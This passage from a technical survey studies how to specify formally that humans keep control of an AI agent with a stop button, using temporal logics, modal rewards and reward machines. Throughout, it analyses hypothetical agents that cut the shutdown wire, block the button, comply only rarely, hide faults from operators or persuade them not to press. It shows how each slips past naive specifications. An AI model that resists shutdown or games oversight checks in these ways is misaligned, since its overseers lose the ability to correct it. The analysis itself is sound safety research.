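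Bloem and colleagues also describe a stricter safeguard, which they call rather strong, that accepts an assumption only if the environment can fulfil it whatever the system does. A tool can test this by swapping the roles of the system and the environment. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) describes a related requirement in earlier work, that the system must be unable to win vacuously by falsifying the assumption. The stop button fails the stricter test because the agent can cut the wire. It would pass if the designers built it so that the agent could neither disconnect nor block it. That is good engineering where it is possible, but then the hardware protects people, and the formula adds only that the agent must turn off.

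Designers can also cause a controller to ignore an instruction by assuming that nobody will give it. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) discuss a device that must eventually grant every request but must withhold its grant for one step after a cancel signal. No controller can guarantee both, because the environment could cancel at every step. Assuming that nobody ever cancels makes the problem solvable, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. They regard this assumption as undesirable and look for weaker ones, such as that every request is eventually followed by a step without a cancel signal.

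Such faults are hard to see by reading a specification. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that GR(1) specifications commonly contain vacuous parts. Their method examines the specification without a particular controller, so it can find redundant requirements, but it would not flag the shutdown rule, because an obedient agent satisfies that rule by shutting down when instructed.

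### From a second robot to a human overseer

Non-conflictingness improves on the shutdown rule, but it suits a second robot better than a person, partly because the algorithm needs the complete game graph, with every state and every move open to either side. The rules of movement supply this in a maze, but for a human overseer, somebody would have to list what people might do in response to anything the agent does. If the model leaves out a way for the agent to obstruct people, the algorithm cannot rule it out.

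The requirement also guarantees only that a press remains possible, however rare the opportunities. Suppose an agent works for one step with the wire intact, cuts the wire, leaves it cut for 997 steps, mends it and starts again. A later press is possible after every history, and the agent always complies when one comes. If the chance of a press is 1% at each opportunity, the first press comes after about 100,000 steps on average, compared with 100 for an agent that leaves the wire alone.

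Majumdar and colleagues point to a related weakness in their method, which assumes a "maximally flexible" environment that can use any opening the strategy leaves. If the second robot had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before continuing to the upper right, the synthesised strategy would prevent it from doing so. People often lack this flexibility. An operator who needs a minute to reach the shutdown button, or a colleague's approval to press it, cannot use an opening that lasts only one step.

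The second robot carries out a fixed task whenever the way is free, but people decide whether to press a stop button, and an agent can influence that decision. Suppose the agent can hide its faults from the operators without losing any output, which lowers the chance of a press from 1% to 0.01% per step. If it still complies with every press, its discounted output rises from about 9.17 to 9.99. The wire is intact, the button is within reach and a press is possible at every step. This agent satisfies the shutdown rule, passes the vacuity check and is non-conflicting, yet its operators almost never learn that they have a reason to press.

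## Requirements about what humans are able to do

An operator can be in control of an agent all year without pressing the stop button, as long as pressing it would have stopped the agent. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on governance, similarly holds that humans must be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary.

A trajectory records only what happened, so if nobody presses the button, the trajectory cannot show what a press would have done. As the previous section showed, LTL therefore cannot distinguish an obedient agent that nobody stops from one that blocks access to the button.

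The formula G c seemed to avoid this problem because its label c, "humans are in control", already describes an ability. We could attach c to the right states because we had designed the environment and knew where the wire was intact, but nobody has a list of the states where c holds in an unfamiliar environment.

### Rewards that depend on what is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study requirements of this kind, which they call modal tasks. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between categorical claims, about what is the case, and modal claims, about what is possible. "Nothing travels faster than light" is categorical, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is modal, and stronger. Their main example of a modal task is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey it without ever going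 back, as long as it never makes going back impossible. They point out that LTL cannot express this instruction.

An ordinary reward R(s, a) depends on the current state s and the action a. A modal reward has a third argument:

R◇(s, a, τ),

where τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward can therefore depend on where the agent could go as well as on where it goes. For example, it might pay 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot get back to the start.

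Their Theorem 3 compares the two kinds of reward by how they rank all policies. In any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal reward. The proof fixes τ and defines R(s, a) as R◇(s, a, τ). But no single ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment unless the modal reward is vacuous. A modal reward is called vacuous when a single ordinary reward gives the right ranking for every τ, so this half of the theorem follows directly from the definition. It remains to show that the tasks people care about are not vacuous.

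We can show it for the button. Let the modal reward be −1 for every step in a state from which Off is unreachable, and 0 otherwise. Now take two versions of the environment. In one, mending the wire works as before. In the other, a cut wire is beyond repair, and an agent that tries to mend it stays in Disconnected. Compare an obedient agent with one that cuts the wire at once and leaves it cut:

| Policy | Modal reward if the wire is repairable | Modal reward if it is not |
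|---|---|---|
| Work until a press, then comply | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the wire at once and stay disconnected | 0 | −9 |

(The −9 uses the discount factor of 0.9.) Neither agent ever tries to mend the wire, so each produces the same trajectories in both versions. An ordinary reward must therefore give each agent the same total in both versions, so it cannot make the two agents tie in one version and differ in the other. A reward that depends on the whole history has the same limitation, as does an LTL formula, because the histories are also the same.

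An engineer who knows the environment can get around the theorem by listing every state from which the start, or a shutdown, is still reachable. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments that nobody has fully described. The objection seems especially strong for human control, because the designers would need to know in advance every irreversible way to disable the button, and a list that is correct in testing may be wrong after deployment.

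They also think modal instructions help when a simulation is inaccurate. An agent that merely avoids unsafe states may pass close to them, and if the danger is greater than in the simulation, the agent may enter one. An agent instructed to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe keeps some distance from the unsafe states.

### Learning what remains possible

An agent can, in principle, learn some modal tasks without a description of the environment. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in an appendix but did not implement or test it. The designer defines a side task, such as "return to the start", with its own reward and discount factor. While the agent does its main job, it also estimates V(s), the most reward it could get on the side task from state s. This requires an off-policy learning rule, which can estimate the value of behaviour the agent isn't currently following. The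 main reward can then depend on V. For the return instruction, Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying the ordinary reward by tanh V(s′), where s′ is the next state and tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values. The agent then gets no reward for moving to a state from which it cannot return.

When we apply the method to the stop button, the agent still gains by staying disconnected. Suppose the side task is to reach Off, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a discount factor of 0.999. The agent's best attempt is worth 0.909 from Working and 0.908 from Disconnected, where it only has to repair the wire first. The formula therefore multiplies output by about 0.72 in both states, and the agent still produces twice as much per step in Disconnected as in Working.

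The calculation counts shutdown as available because the *agent* could bring it about. Skalse and Abate come close to this problem in a footnote, which is the nearest their paper gets to discussing human control. They note that their method arguably excludes an instruction to avoid every state in which feedback could no longer reach the agent, because that instruction makes sense only with more than one agent. The rest of the application to the button is an inference from their definitions.

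### A path to shutdown

Computation tree logic (CTL) can also express reachability. It combines the temporal operators of LTL with two quantifiers over continuations, A ("on every continuation") and E ("on some continuation"). EF o means that some continuation leads to Off. AG EF o means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to Off.

Suppose first that we evaluate AG EF o over everything the agent could do. From Disconnected, the agent could mend the wire, somebody could press the button, and the agent could comply. Every state therefore has a path to Off, and the formula is true. If a cut wire cannot be repaired, the formula is false even for an obedient agent, because the agent *could* cut the wire. Evaluated this way, the formula describes the environment rather than how a particular agent behaves.

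We can instead fix a policy and keep only the transitions that occur under it. The formula then separates most of the agents we have met:

| Policy | AG EF o under this policy |
|---|---|
| Work until a press, then comply | true |
| Cut the wire at once and never mend it | false |
| Cut the wire at every press, mend it and go back to work | false |
| Keep people away from the button | false |
| At each press, comply with probability one in a million; otherwise cut the wire, mend it and go back to work | true |

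The agent that blocks access now fails, although it follows the same trajectory as the obedient one. For the obedient agent, CTL also covers the continuations in which somebody presses the button, much as non-conflictingness does.

The last row shows that EF requires only one suitable continuation, however improbable. With a 1% chance of a press at each working step, this agent runs for about 100 million steps before it shuts down, and people press the button a million times on average. CTL treats human decisions, chance events and the agent's choices alike, as branches that the system might take.

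### What people can force

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) distinguishes these by naming the parties. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F o means that the group A has a strategy that leads to Off whatever everyone else does. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) illustrates the operator with a self-driving cab. The formula ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩F *destination* means that the cab can deliver its passenger, and ⟨⟨passenger⟩⟩(¬*dead* U *destination*) means that the passenger can ensure they arrive alive even if the cab does not cooperate. Examples in the ATL literature include cabs, trains and voting, so applying the logic to a stop button is a small extrapolation.

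To apply it, we replace the 1% chance of a press with a human choice. At each step in Working, people either press or wait while the agent chooses its own action. A press has no effect if the agent cuts the wire in the same step. ⟨⟨human, agent⟩⟩F o is then true in Working, because the two can together cause a shutdown. ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F o is false, because the agent can cut the wire before any press takes effect.

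ATL operators can also nest. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, note that this may be necessary when one agent can give another an ability or take it away. For the button, we could write

¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨human⟩⟩F o,

One possible requirement is that the agent has no strategy that leads to a state in which humans cannot force a shutdown. This resembles a security requirement. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues write in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) that many security properties concern the inability of unauthorised users to compromise a system. Here the formula is false as long as the agent has any means of permanently cutting the wire, so only a change to the hardware can make it true.

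For training, it is more useful to fix the agent's policy again and ask what people can force against it. ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F o is true against the obedient agent, since a press now leads to Off two steps later. It is false against the agent that complies once in a million times, if we treat that agent's random draws as the moves of another player. ATL counts a strategy only if it works on every path, and on one path the draw goes against the humans every time. The drawback is that a button that fails only once in a billion presses also gives people no control by this standard. Probabilistic versions of the logic can instead require a strategy to succeed with at least a given probability.

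ATL can also rule out the agent from the previous section that kept its wire intact for only one step in 998. That agent satisfies ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F o, because people could hold the button down until the wire was intact. But it fails if we require that people can force a shutdown within two steps from every state the policy reaches. The obedient agent still passes. Of the formulas so far, this requirement comes closest to "humans remain in control".

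### Having a strategy without knowing which it is

The definition so far assumes that people can see the exact state of the system. Suppose there are two switches, and the agent has secretly connected only one of them. Pressing the dead switch locks the console. Whichever switch is live, people have a winning strategy, which is to press that switch. But they cannot tell which one is live, so they don't know which strategy to use.

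ATL with imperfect information rules out this hollow ability through two conditions, which Tabatabaei and Jamroga set out. A strategy must prescribe the same choice in any two states the person cannot distinguish, and it must succeed from every state the person considers possible. With the two switches, no strategy meets both conditions, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F o becomes false.

These conditions also catch the agent that hid its faults from the operators, which had passed every test in the previous section. Suppose an agent either has a fault from the start, written f, or never develops one. Its operators want to be able to turn it off if it is faulty and leave it running if it is not:

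⟨⟨human⟩⟩((f → F o) ∧ (¬f → G ¬o)).

(Strictly, this belongs to ATL*, a larger logic that allows such combinations inside the strategy operator.) If the agent complies with every press and the fault is visible, people can press exactly when they see it, and the formula is true. If the agent hides the fault, any strategy must treat sound and faulty agents alike, so it either stops a sound agent or leaves a faulty one running. The formula is then false even though the button works perfectly. It would also be false if the fault were simply hard to see, so we cannot use it to determine whether the agent is concealing anything.

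A knowledge operator, K, can express what the human operators do not know. K f is true for a person if f holds in every state that the person cannot distinguish from the actual one. Tabatabaei and Jamroga use K to specify that a voter under pressure from a coercer should be able to vote either way without the coercer ever learning which. Oversight calls for the reverse requirement, that the agent must not be able to keep the human operators from learning whether it has a fault.

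Partial knowledge also matters. In a referendum on two proposals, a coercer might narrow four possible ballots down to two without learning the vote on either proposal. Tabatabaei and Jamroga therefore measure uncertainty as the logarithm of the number of remaining possibilities, which falls from 2 bits to 1 here. Operators trying to locate a fault could measure their progress the same way.

A strategy may also be too complicated for anyone to carry out. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use NatATL, a variant of ATL that counts only strategies that fit into a short list of rules, such as "if the alarm sounds, press; otherwise wait". The designer limits the total length of the conditions. Because the number of candidate lists grows exponentially with that limit, they had a language model propose strategies and a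 conventional model checker accept or reject them. The combined system gave the correct answer about 92% of the time. NatATL seems to suit a tired operator better than unrestricted ATL, although it limits the complexity of the rules and not the time a person has to apply them.

Checking which outcomes people can force is computationally hard once we account for what they cannot see. According to Mikulski and colleagues, it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems even when strategies depend only on the current state. When several people act together and remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

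### Would people have decided otherwise?

An agent can also influence operators without hiding anything from them. Suppose it reassures an operator so persistently that the operator decides not to press the switch. The operator still knows about the fault, knows which switch to press and is able to press it, so all the formulas about ability remain true. *Human Control* (2023) separately requires, as a condition of control, that the agent not inappropriately influence the human's decision to disengage.

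To detect such influence, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Computer security has a similar requirement, called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) restates their definition for two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if, after any sequence of commands, the second group observes exactly what it would have observed without the first group's commands. For the stop button, the agent replaces the first group, and the operators' decision replaces the observation. This parallel is an inference from the definitions, since the security papers are about programs leaking secrets.

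No test on single trajectories can establish noninterference. *Hypercontracts* (2021) shows this with a small digital circuit that has a secret input and a public output. In the simplest case, where each is a single bit, a circuit that always outputs 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always outputs 1. So "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1" are each acceptable trajectories. But a circuit that produces both is copying its secret to the output, and we can only show this by comparing the two trajectories.

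A requirement on a set of trajectories taken together is called a hyperproperty. As Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAAL HyperLTL*, note, neither LTL nor CTL can express noninterference, because both lack a way to reason about several trajectories simultaneously. HyperLTL adds this by giving each trajectory a name. For the button, we might write

∀t ∀t′. G(f_t ↔ f_t′) → G(p_t ↔ p_t′).

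This means that if two trajectories t and t′ agree at every step on whether the agent has a fault, they also agree at every step on whether somebody presses the button. The agent's behaviour may differ between t and t′, but it must not affect the decision to press the button.

The formula is too strict for people, because they are not deterministic. Two operators may decide differently by chance even if the agent treats them identically, so it makes more sense to compare probabilities. The agent that hid its faults lowered the chance of a press from 1% to 0.01% per step. The chance that somebody presses within a hundred steps is 63% if the faults are visible and 1% if they are hidden. The comparison needs a deadline, such as the hundred steps here, because without one both probabilities are 100%.

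Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, show that such comparisons are often practical. Checking probabilistic hyperproperties on an MDP is undecidable in general, but many comparisons between the probabilities of events take only polynomial time, because once the policies are fixed, a program can compute each probability separately. To check that two events have nearly the same probability under every choice of policy, their method assigns a reward of 1 to the first event and −1 to the second, then finds the highest and lowest expected totals. They tested it on John von Neumann's method for simulating a fair coin with a biased one, which flips the coin twice, uses the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If the bias may vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, the probabilities of the two outcomes may differ, but by no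 more than 0.1.

Noninterference also forbids too much. An agent that honestly reports a fault makes a press more likely than one that stays silent, but that difference in probability doesn't show which agent did something wrong. Ordinary accounts of manipulation are narrower. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it as influence that, at least in typical cases, bypasses a person's rational capabilities. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that definitions vary in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A usable formula would need a standard of comparison, such as what the operators would decide if they had the relevant facts and nobody was pressuring them. Someone has to choose that standard before HyperLTL can be used to state the comparison.

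### Training agents on hyperproperties

Reinforcement learning can already use some HyperLTL formulas as objectives. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, present a method, HypRL, for tasks in which what one agent should do depends on another. A typical formula has the form ∀t ∃t′, "for every trajectory of the first agent, there is a trajectory of the second such that …". HypRL works in three steps:

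1. It replaces "there is a trajectory t′" with a rule that chooses t′ in response to t. Logicians call such a rule a Skolem function.
2. It replaces true and false with a number that measures how nearly the trajectories satisfy the formula. For "reach the goal", this number is 1 minus the distance to the goal. "Eventually" takes the highest value over the steps so far, and "always" takes the lowest.
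3. It uses the number as a reward for a standard learning algorithm, which trains both agents together.

In one experiment, two agents had to reach their goals on a grid without ever colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the same learning algorithm on its own and with a version that added a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The results are averages after 1,000 training episodes:

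| Map | Steps: plain | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: plain | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HypRL was much faster on three of the four maps. But on ISR and Pentagon its agents still collided, on average slightly more often than agents without any formula, even though the formula, which shaped the reward, forbids collisions. Only the shield prevented every violation, which matters more than speed for a requirement such as "never disconnect the humans".

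In another task, a firefighting drone and a medical drone had to stay close together, and the medical drone had to wait for each fire to be out before entering. On a 3 × 3 grid, drones trained with HypRL rescued all the victims in about 144 steps, compared with 787 for drones trained with a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, the HypRL drones needed about 8,058 steps, while the others failed to finish within 10,000. However, the appendix reports that drones trained with a second hand-written reward took about 7,058 steps on the larger grid, so HypRL's advantage there depends on which baseline is used.

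HypRL mostly outperformed the baselines on the remaining tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine must trade treasure against time, it collected more treasure. It also usually reached a given amount in fewer steps, although one baseline with 1,000 episodes of training needed only 40 steps for an amount that took HypRL 184. HypRL found more solutions to small instances of the Post correspondence problem, a domino-matching puzzle that is undecidable in general. When two agents trained with HypRL had to share a single resource, each got 40 to 45 units per episode out of an ideal 50. Agents trained with the hand-written rewards did worse at combining high use with equal shares.

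HypRL requires agents that see the whole environment and act under central control. A successor, *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), relaxes both requirements. It still trains the agents centrally, but each agent then acts on its own partial observations. The paper reports clear advantages over the baselines in firefighting and in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II.

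None of the HypRL tasks involves noninterference or a human overseer, and applying HypRL to the stop button faces two obstacles. HypRL trains the policies behind all the trajectories in a formula, but the learner does not control the people who decide whether to press the button. The learner would also need a model of how they decide, or a great many real decisions to learn from.

The other obstacle is a new form of vacuous success. If both trajectories in the noninterference formula come from the agent's own policy, the agent can satisfy it by making sure that nobody ever presses the button, because the operators' decisions are then the same on every trajectory. To prevent this, a designer would have to compare the agent with a fixed baseline or add the requirement that people can force a shutdown. HyperATL*, the logic presented in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021),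 can express both kinds of requirement because it combines ATL's strategy operator with comparisons between trajectories. However, HypRL accepts only HyperLTL.

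## Turning a temporal formula into rewards

HypRL creates rewards by measuring how nearly a set of trajectories satisfies a formula. When a formula concerns one trajectory at a time, most researchers use an automaton instead. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe four steps that most of these methods share:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts the trajectories that satisfy it.
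2. Combine the automaton with the environment in a product MDP.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions of the product, so that a high total roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run a standard learning algorithm on the result.

The third step causes most of the trouble, although not for G c, where all four are simple.

### G c in the button example

The automaton for G c has two states, *clean* and *violated*. It starts in clean and reads the labels of each state the agent enters. It stays in clean as long as c is true, moves to violated the first time c is false, and then stays there.

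The product pairs each of the four environment states with each of the two automaton states. That makes eight combinations, but Disconnected cannot occur with clean, because entering Disconnected is itself the violation. Seven combined states remain. The reward is 1 for every transition that ends in clean and 0 for every other transition:

| Combined state | Action | Next combined state | Reward |
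|---|---|---|---|
| Working, clean | keep working | Pressed, clean (probability 0.01), otherwise Working, clean | 1 |
| Working, clean | cut the wire | Disconnected, violated | 0 |
| Pressed, clean | comply | Off, clean | 1 |
| Pressed, clean | cut the wire | Disconnected, violated | 0 |
| Off, clean | wait | Off, clean | 1 |
| Disconnected, violated | stay | Disconnected, violated | 0 |
| Disconnected, violated | mend the wire | Working, violated | 0 |
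| Working, violated | keep working | Pressed, violated (0.01), otherwise Working, violated | 0 |
| Working, violated | cut the wire | Disconnected, violated | 0 |
| Pressed, violated | comply | Off, violated | 0 |
| Pressed, violated | cut the wire | Disconnected, violated | 0 |
| Off, violated | wait | Off, violated | 0 |

Each policy's score is now its average reward per step in the long run. A trajectory that never leaves clean averages 1, while one with a violation averages 0, however late the violation comes, because only finitely many of its steps have a nonzero reward. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying G c for every policy, not only the best one. Alur and colleagues prove that this construction works for every requirement of the form "always stay within these labels" or "eventually reach one of these labels".

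The zeros in the lower part of the table reflect the indifference described earlier, since mending the wire brings no reward once the agent has violated G c. A designer could give the agent a reason to mend it by adding a reward of 0.5 for each connected step after a violation. But the average reward would then no longer equal the probability of satisfying G c. Suppose one policy keeps humans in control throughout with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends their control permanently, while another keeps them in control throughout with probability 0.3 and otherwise soon restores their control permanently. The second policy now scores 0.65 and the first 0.6. The second may well be the better choice, but it is less likely to satisfy G c.

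### Reward machines

An automaton that pays rewards in this way is a reward machine. Formally, it consists of

- a finite set U of machine states,
- an initial state u₀,
- an update function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the labels just read, and
- a reward function δᵣ, which gives the reward for that step.

For G c, U is {clean, violated} and u₀ is clean. If the machine is in clean and reads c, δᵤ keeps it there; otherwise, δᵤ sends it to violated. The function δᵣ is 1 if the machine ends the step in clean. In some versions, both functions also take the environment's states and the agent's actions as inputs.

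The idea goes back at least to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached rewards to temporal formulas about the past and added enough memory to the state to evaluate them. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines under that name in 2018.

Standard learning algorithms assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The rewards for G c are not Markovian in the original environment, because an agent that keeps working in Working earns 1 if it has never cut the wire and 0 if it has. In the product, these two cases correspond to different states, so each transition has a single reward. Since δᵤ is deterministic, the next combined state also depends only on the current one and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP.

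The learner can train in the product without knowing the transition probabilities. It takes a step in the real environment or a simulator, reads the labels, and updates the machine's state. The finished policy chooses each action based on both the environment state and the machine state, so the machine has to keep running after training.

### Using one experience several times

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With a reward machine, it keeps a separate table Qᵤ for each machine state u. After a step from s to s′ that earns r and moves the machine to u′, it makes the update

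Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a)),

where α is a small step size and γ is the discount factor.

The environment behaves the same way whatever state the machine is in. A learner that knows the machine can therefore use each step to update every table, by computing the reward the step would have earned in each machine state and the machine state that would have followed. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this method in their original algorithm.

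Reuse is particularly useful for G c. Suppose the agent cuts the wire on the third step of a training run and later mends it. Without reuse, the agent would learn nothing from the rest of the run about how to act with a clean record. Reuse lets each later step from Working to Pressed update both tables, with a reward of 1 in the clean table and 0 in the violated table.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) show that their version of the algorithm converges to an optimal policy despite the extra updates, because it does what Q-learning would do in the product, except that it updates several product states in parallel. This holds under the usual conditions: bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state and action, and step sizes that shrink at the right rate.

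### Committing to a guess about the future

A violation of G c is final, but no finite history is enough to determine whether a trajectory satisfies G F c, "connected infinitely often". A Büchi automaton handles such formulas by marking some of its states as accepting. It accepts an infinite trajectory if it enters an accepting state infinitely often. For G F c, it needs only two states, an accepting one for "connected at the latest step" and a non-accepting one for "disconnected".

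No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes F G c, "connected at every step from some point on". If one did, we could feed it connected steps until it entered an accepting state, then one disconnected step, then connected steps until it entered an accepting state again, and so on forever. It would accept this trajectory, which violates F G c because it contains infinitely many disconnections.

The remedy is to let the agent guess when the connection has become permanent. The automaton stays in its first state until the agent declares "from now on, always connected", then moves to an accepting state and remains there as long as c is true. A single disconnection after the declaration sends it permanently to a rejecting state. In the product, the declaration is an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control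 Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that an agent cannot take back a wrong guess, but it can guess better in the next training episode.

Some automata with guesses are unsafe to use, because the right guess may depend on events that have not happened yet. For example, every trajectory satisfies the formula "somebody presses the button within a hundred steps, or nobody does", so the formula should not favour any policy. But suppose the automaton requires a guess at the first step about which half will come true. An obedient agent guesses "press" and is right 63% of the time. An agent that guesses "no press" and immediately cuts the button's wire is right every time. This automaton therefore gives the agent a reason to disable the button.

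*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which stop guessing once they enter the part with the accepting states. The faulty automaton above has this form too, so the form alone is not enough. The paper also requires the highest probability of acceptance in the product to equal the highest probability of satisfying the formula in the original environment. Known constructions produce such an automaton for every omega-regular objective.

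An agent that can postpone its guess also avoids a flaw in an earlier method, which assigned positive and negative rewards using a different kind of automaton. Hahn and colleagues describe a four-cell grid where the agent's first move takes it at random to one of two good cells, and the task is to end up in either one and stay there. The agent always succeeds if it moves once and then stays put. But the earlier method had to choose one of the two cells in advance and reward only that one. If the two cells are equally likely, the best policy for reaching the chosen cell succeeds only two thirds of the time.

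### When the discount factor is too low

Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum, not a long-run average. If an agent can satisfy G c with certainty, this makes no difference to the best policy, whatever the discount factor, because only an agent that never violates the formula earns 1 at every step.

The choice matters when certainty is out of reach. Suppose the agent must first choose between two wires. Wire A has a 1% chance of failing during installation and otherwise lasts forever. Wire B installs without trouble but breaks with a small probability b at every later step, whatever the agent does. G c holds with probability 0.99 under wire A and 0 under wire B, because wire B is certain to break eventually. With the rewards from our table, the discounted totals are

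A: 0.99 / (1 − γ)  B: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − b)).

If b is one in ten thousand and γ is 0.9, the agent earns 9.90 with wire A and 9.99 with wire B, so it picks the wire that is bound to fail. It picks wire A only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + 99b). This threshold is about 0.91 when b is one in a thousand, 0.99 when it is one in ten thousand, and 0.9999 when it is one in a million. To set γ correctly, a designer would have to know b, which is one of the transition probabilities the agent is supposed to learn.

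Alur and colleagues prove that a cleverer reward machine can't remove the problem. In their example, one action reaches a goal quickly but sometimes fails, and another is slow but certain to succeed. For any rewards and discount factor the designer fixes beforehand, some transition probabilities make the certain route so slow that the unreliable one earns more. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and they note that it adapts easily to safety requirements. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids the issue by assuming a deterministic environment, but an environment in which people press a stop button at unpredictable times isn't deterministic.

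### Two schemes for Büchi acceptance

Hahn and colleagues replace the requirement of infinitely many accepting transitions with a single rewarded event. Each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it does. Otherwise the run continues. A trajectory with infinitely many accepting transitions ends this way with probability 1, but one with only finitely many can also end this way, and the agent is then rewarded even though the formula isn't satisfied. For G F c with ζ = 0.99, an agent that leaves the wire connected for 100 steps and then cuts it for good still receives the reward 63% of the time, compared with 1% for ζ = 0.9999.

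They prove that every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy. For the threshold ζ′ it is enough that

(1 − ζ′) × f < d,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and d is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the unknown environment.

When some policy succeeds with certainty, every ζ works in theory, but their experiments show that a low value can still mislead a learner. In a model with 41 states, the agent chooses between a path that has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, and a path that has none until it ends in success. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, the algorithm estimated the same value for both paths and succeeded half the time. Its success rate jumped to 1 once ζ was high enough for the estimates to differ, although the estimate for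 the failing path fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

Bozkurt and colleagues let the run continue and use two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount future rewards by γ_B. Other states give no reward and discount by γ, which must approach 1 faster than γ_B does. A trajectory that stays in accepting states forever receives a total discounted reward of 1, and steps in other states reduce the total only slightly. As both factors approach 1, the value of each policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

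This can happen slowly, as we can see from the earlier agent that always cuts the wire in Working and mends it with probability 0.001 per step. It satisfies G F c with certainty, so its value under this scheme should be 1:

| γ_B (connected) | γ (disconnected) | Value of this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | 0.91 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 | 0.999 |

With the factors in the first row, the learner would choose a policy that keeps the wire connected throughout half of all runs and loses control forever in the other half, since that policy is worth 0.5. This is a mistake under G F c. The error can also favour people, because a low discount factor rewards frequent control, while the value in the correct limit does not depend on how often people have control.

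Designers cannot simply choose an extremely high discount factor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the factor approaches 1, and that the critical value is hard to estimate because it depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) likewise finds it unclear how to choose, in practice, the settings that the optimality guarantees depend on. Dropping the discount can also fail. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if Q-learning starts with every estimate at 1 and receives a reward only at the end, it may never lower any of them. An agent that stays in Disconnected would keep copying the estimate of 1 from one step to the next.

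### Average rewards and the need for memory

Long-run averages worked perfectly for G c, but they don't work for every formula. Alur and colleagues found that for G F c, no reward machine that reads only labels gives the right optimum in every environment, because a trajectory can satisfy G F c while c is true so rarely that it hardly affects the average. They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could succeed.

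*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) first shows that memoryless rewards are not enough, even when the designer knows every transition probability. For example, suppose a car can stay on the road or visit a petrol station, and must visit the station exactly once. Every successful trajectory ends with the car staying on the road forever, so its average reward equals the reward for a step on the road. A car that never visits the station gets the same average. Any memoryless reward that makes success optimal therefore makes this failure optimal too.

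The same argument applies to G c and the button. An obedient agent ends in Off with probability 1, so its average reward is the reward for waiting in Off. An agent that cuts the wire once, mends it and then obeys also ends in Off and gets the same average, although it has violated G c.

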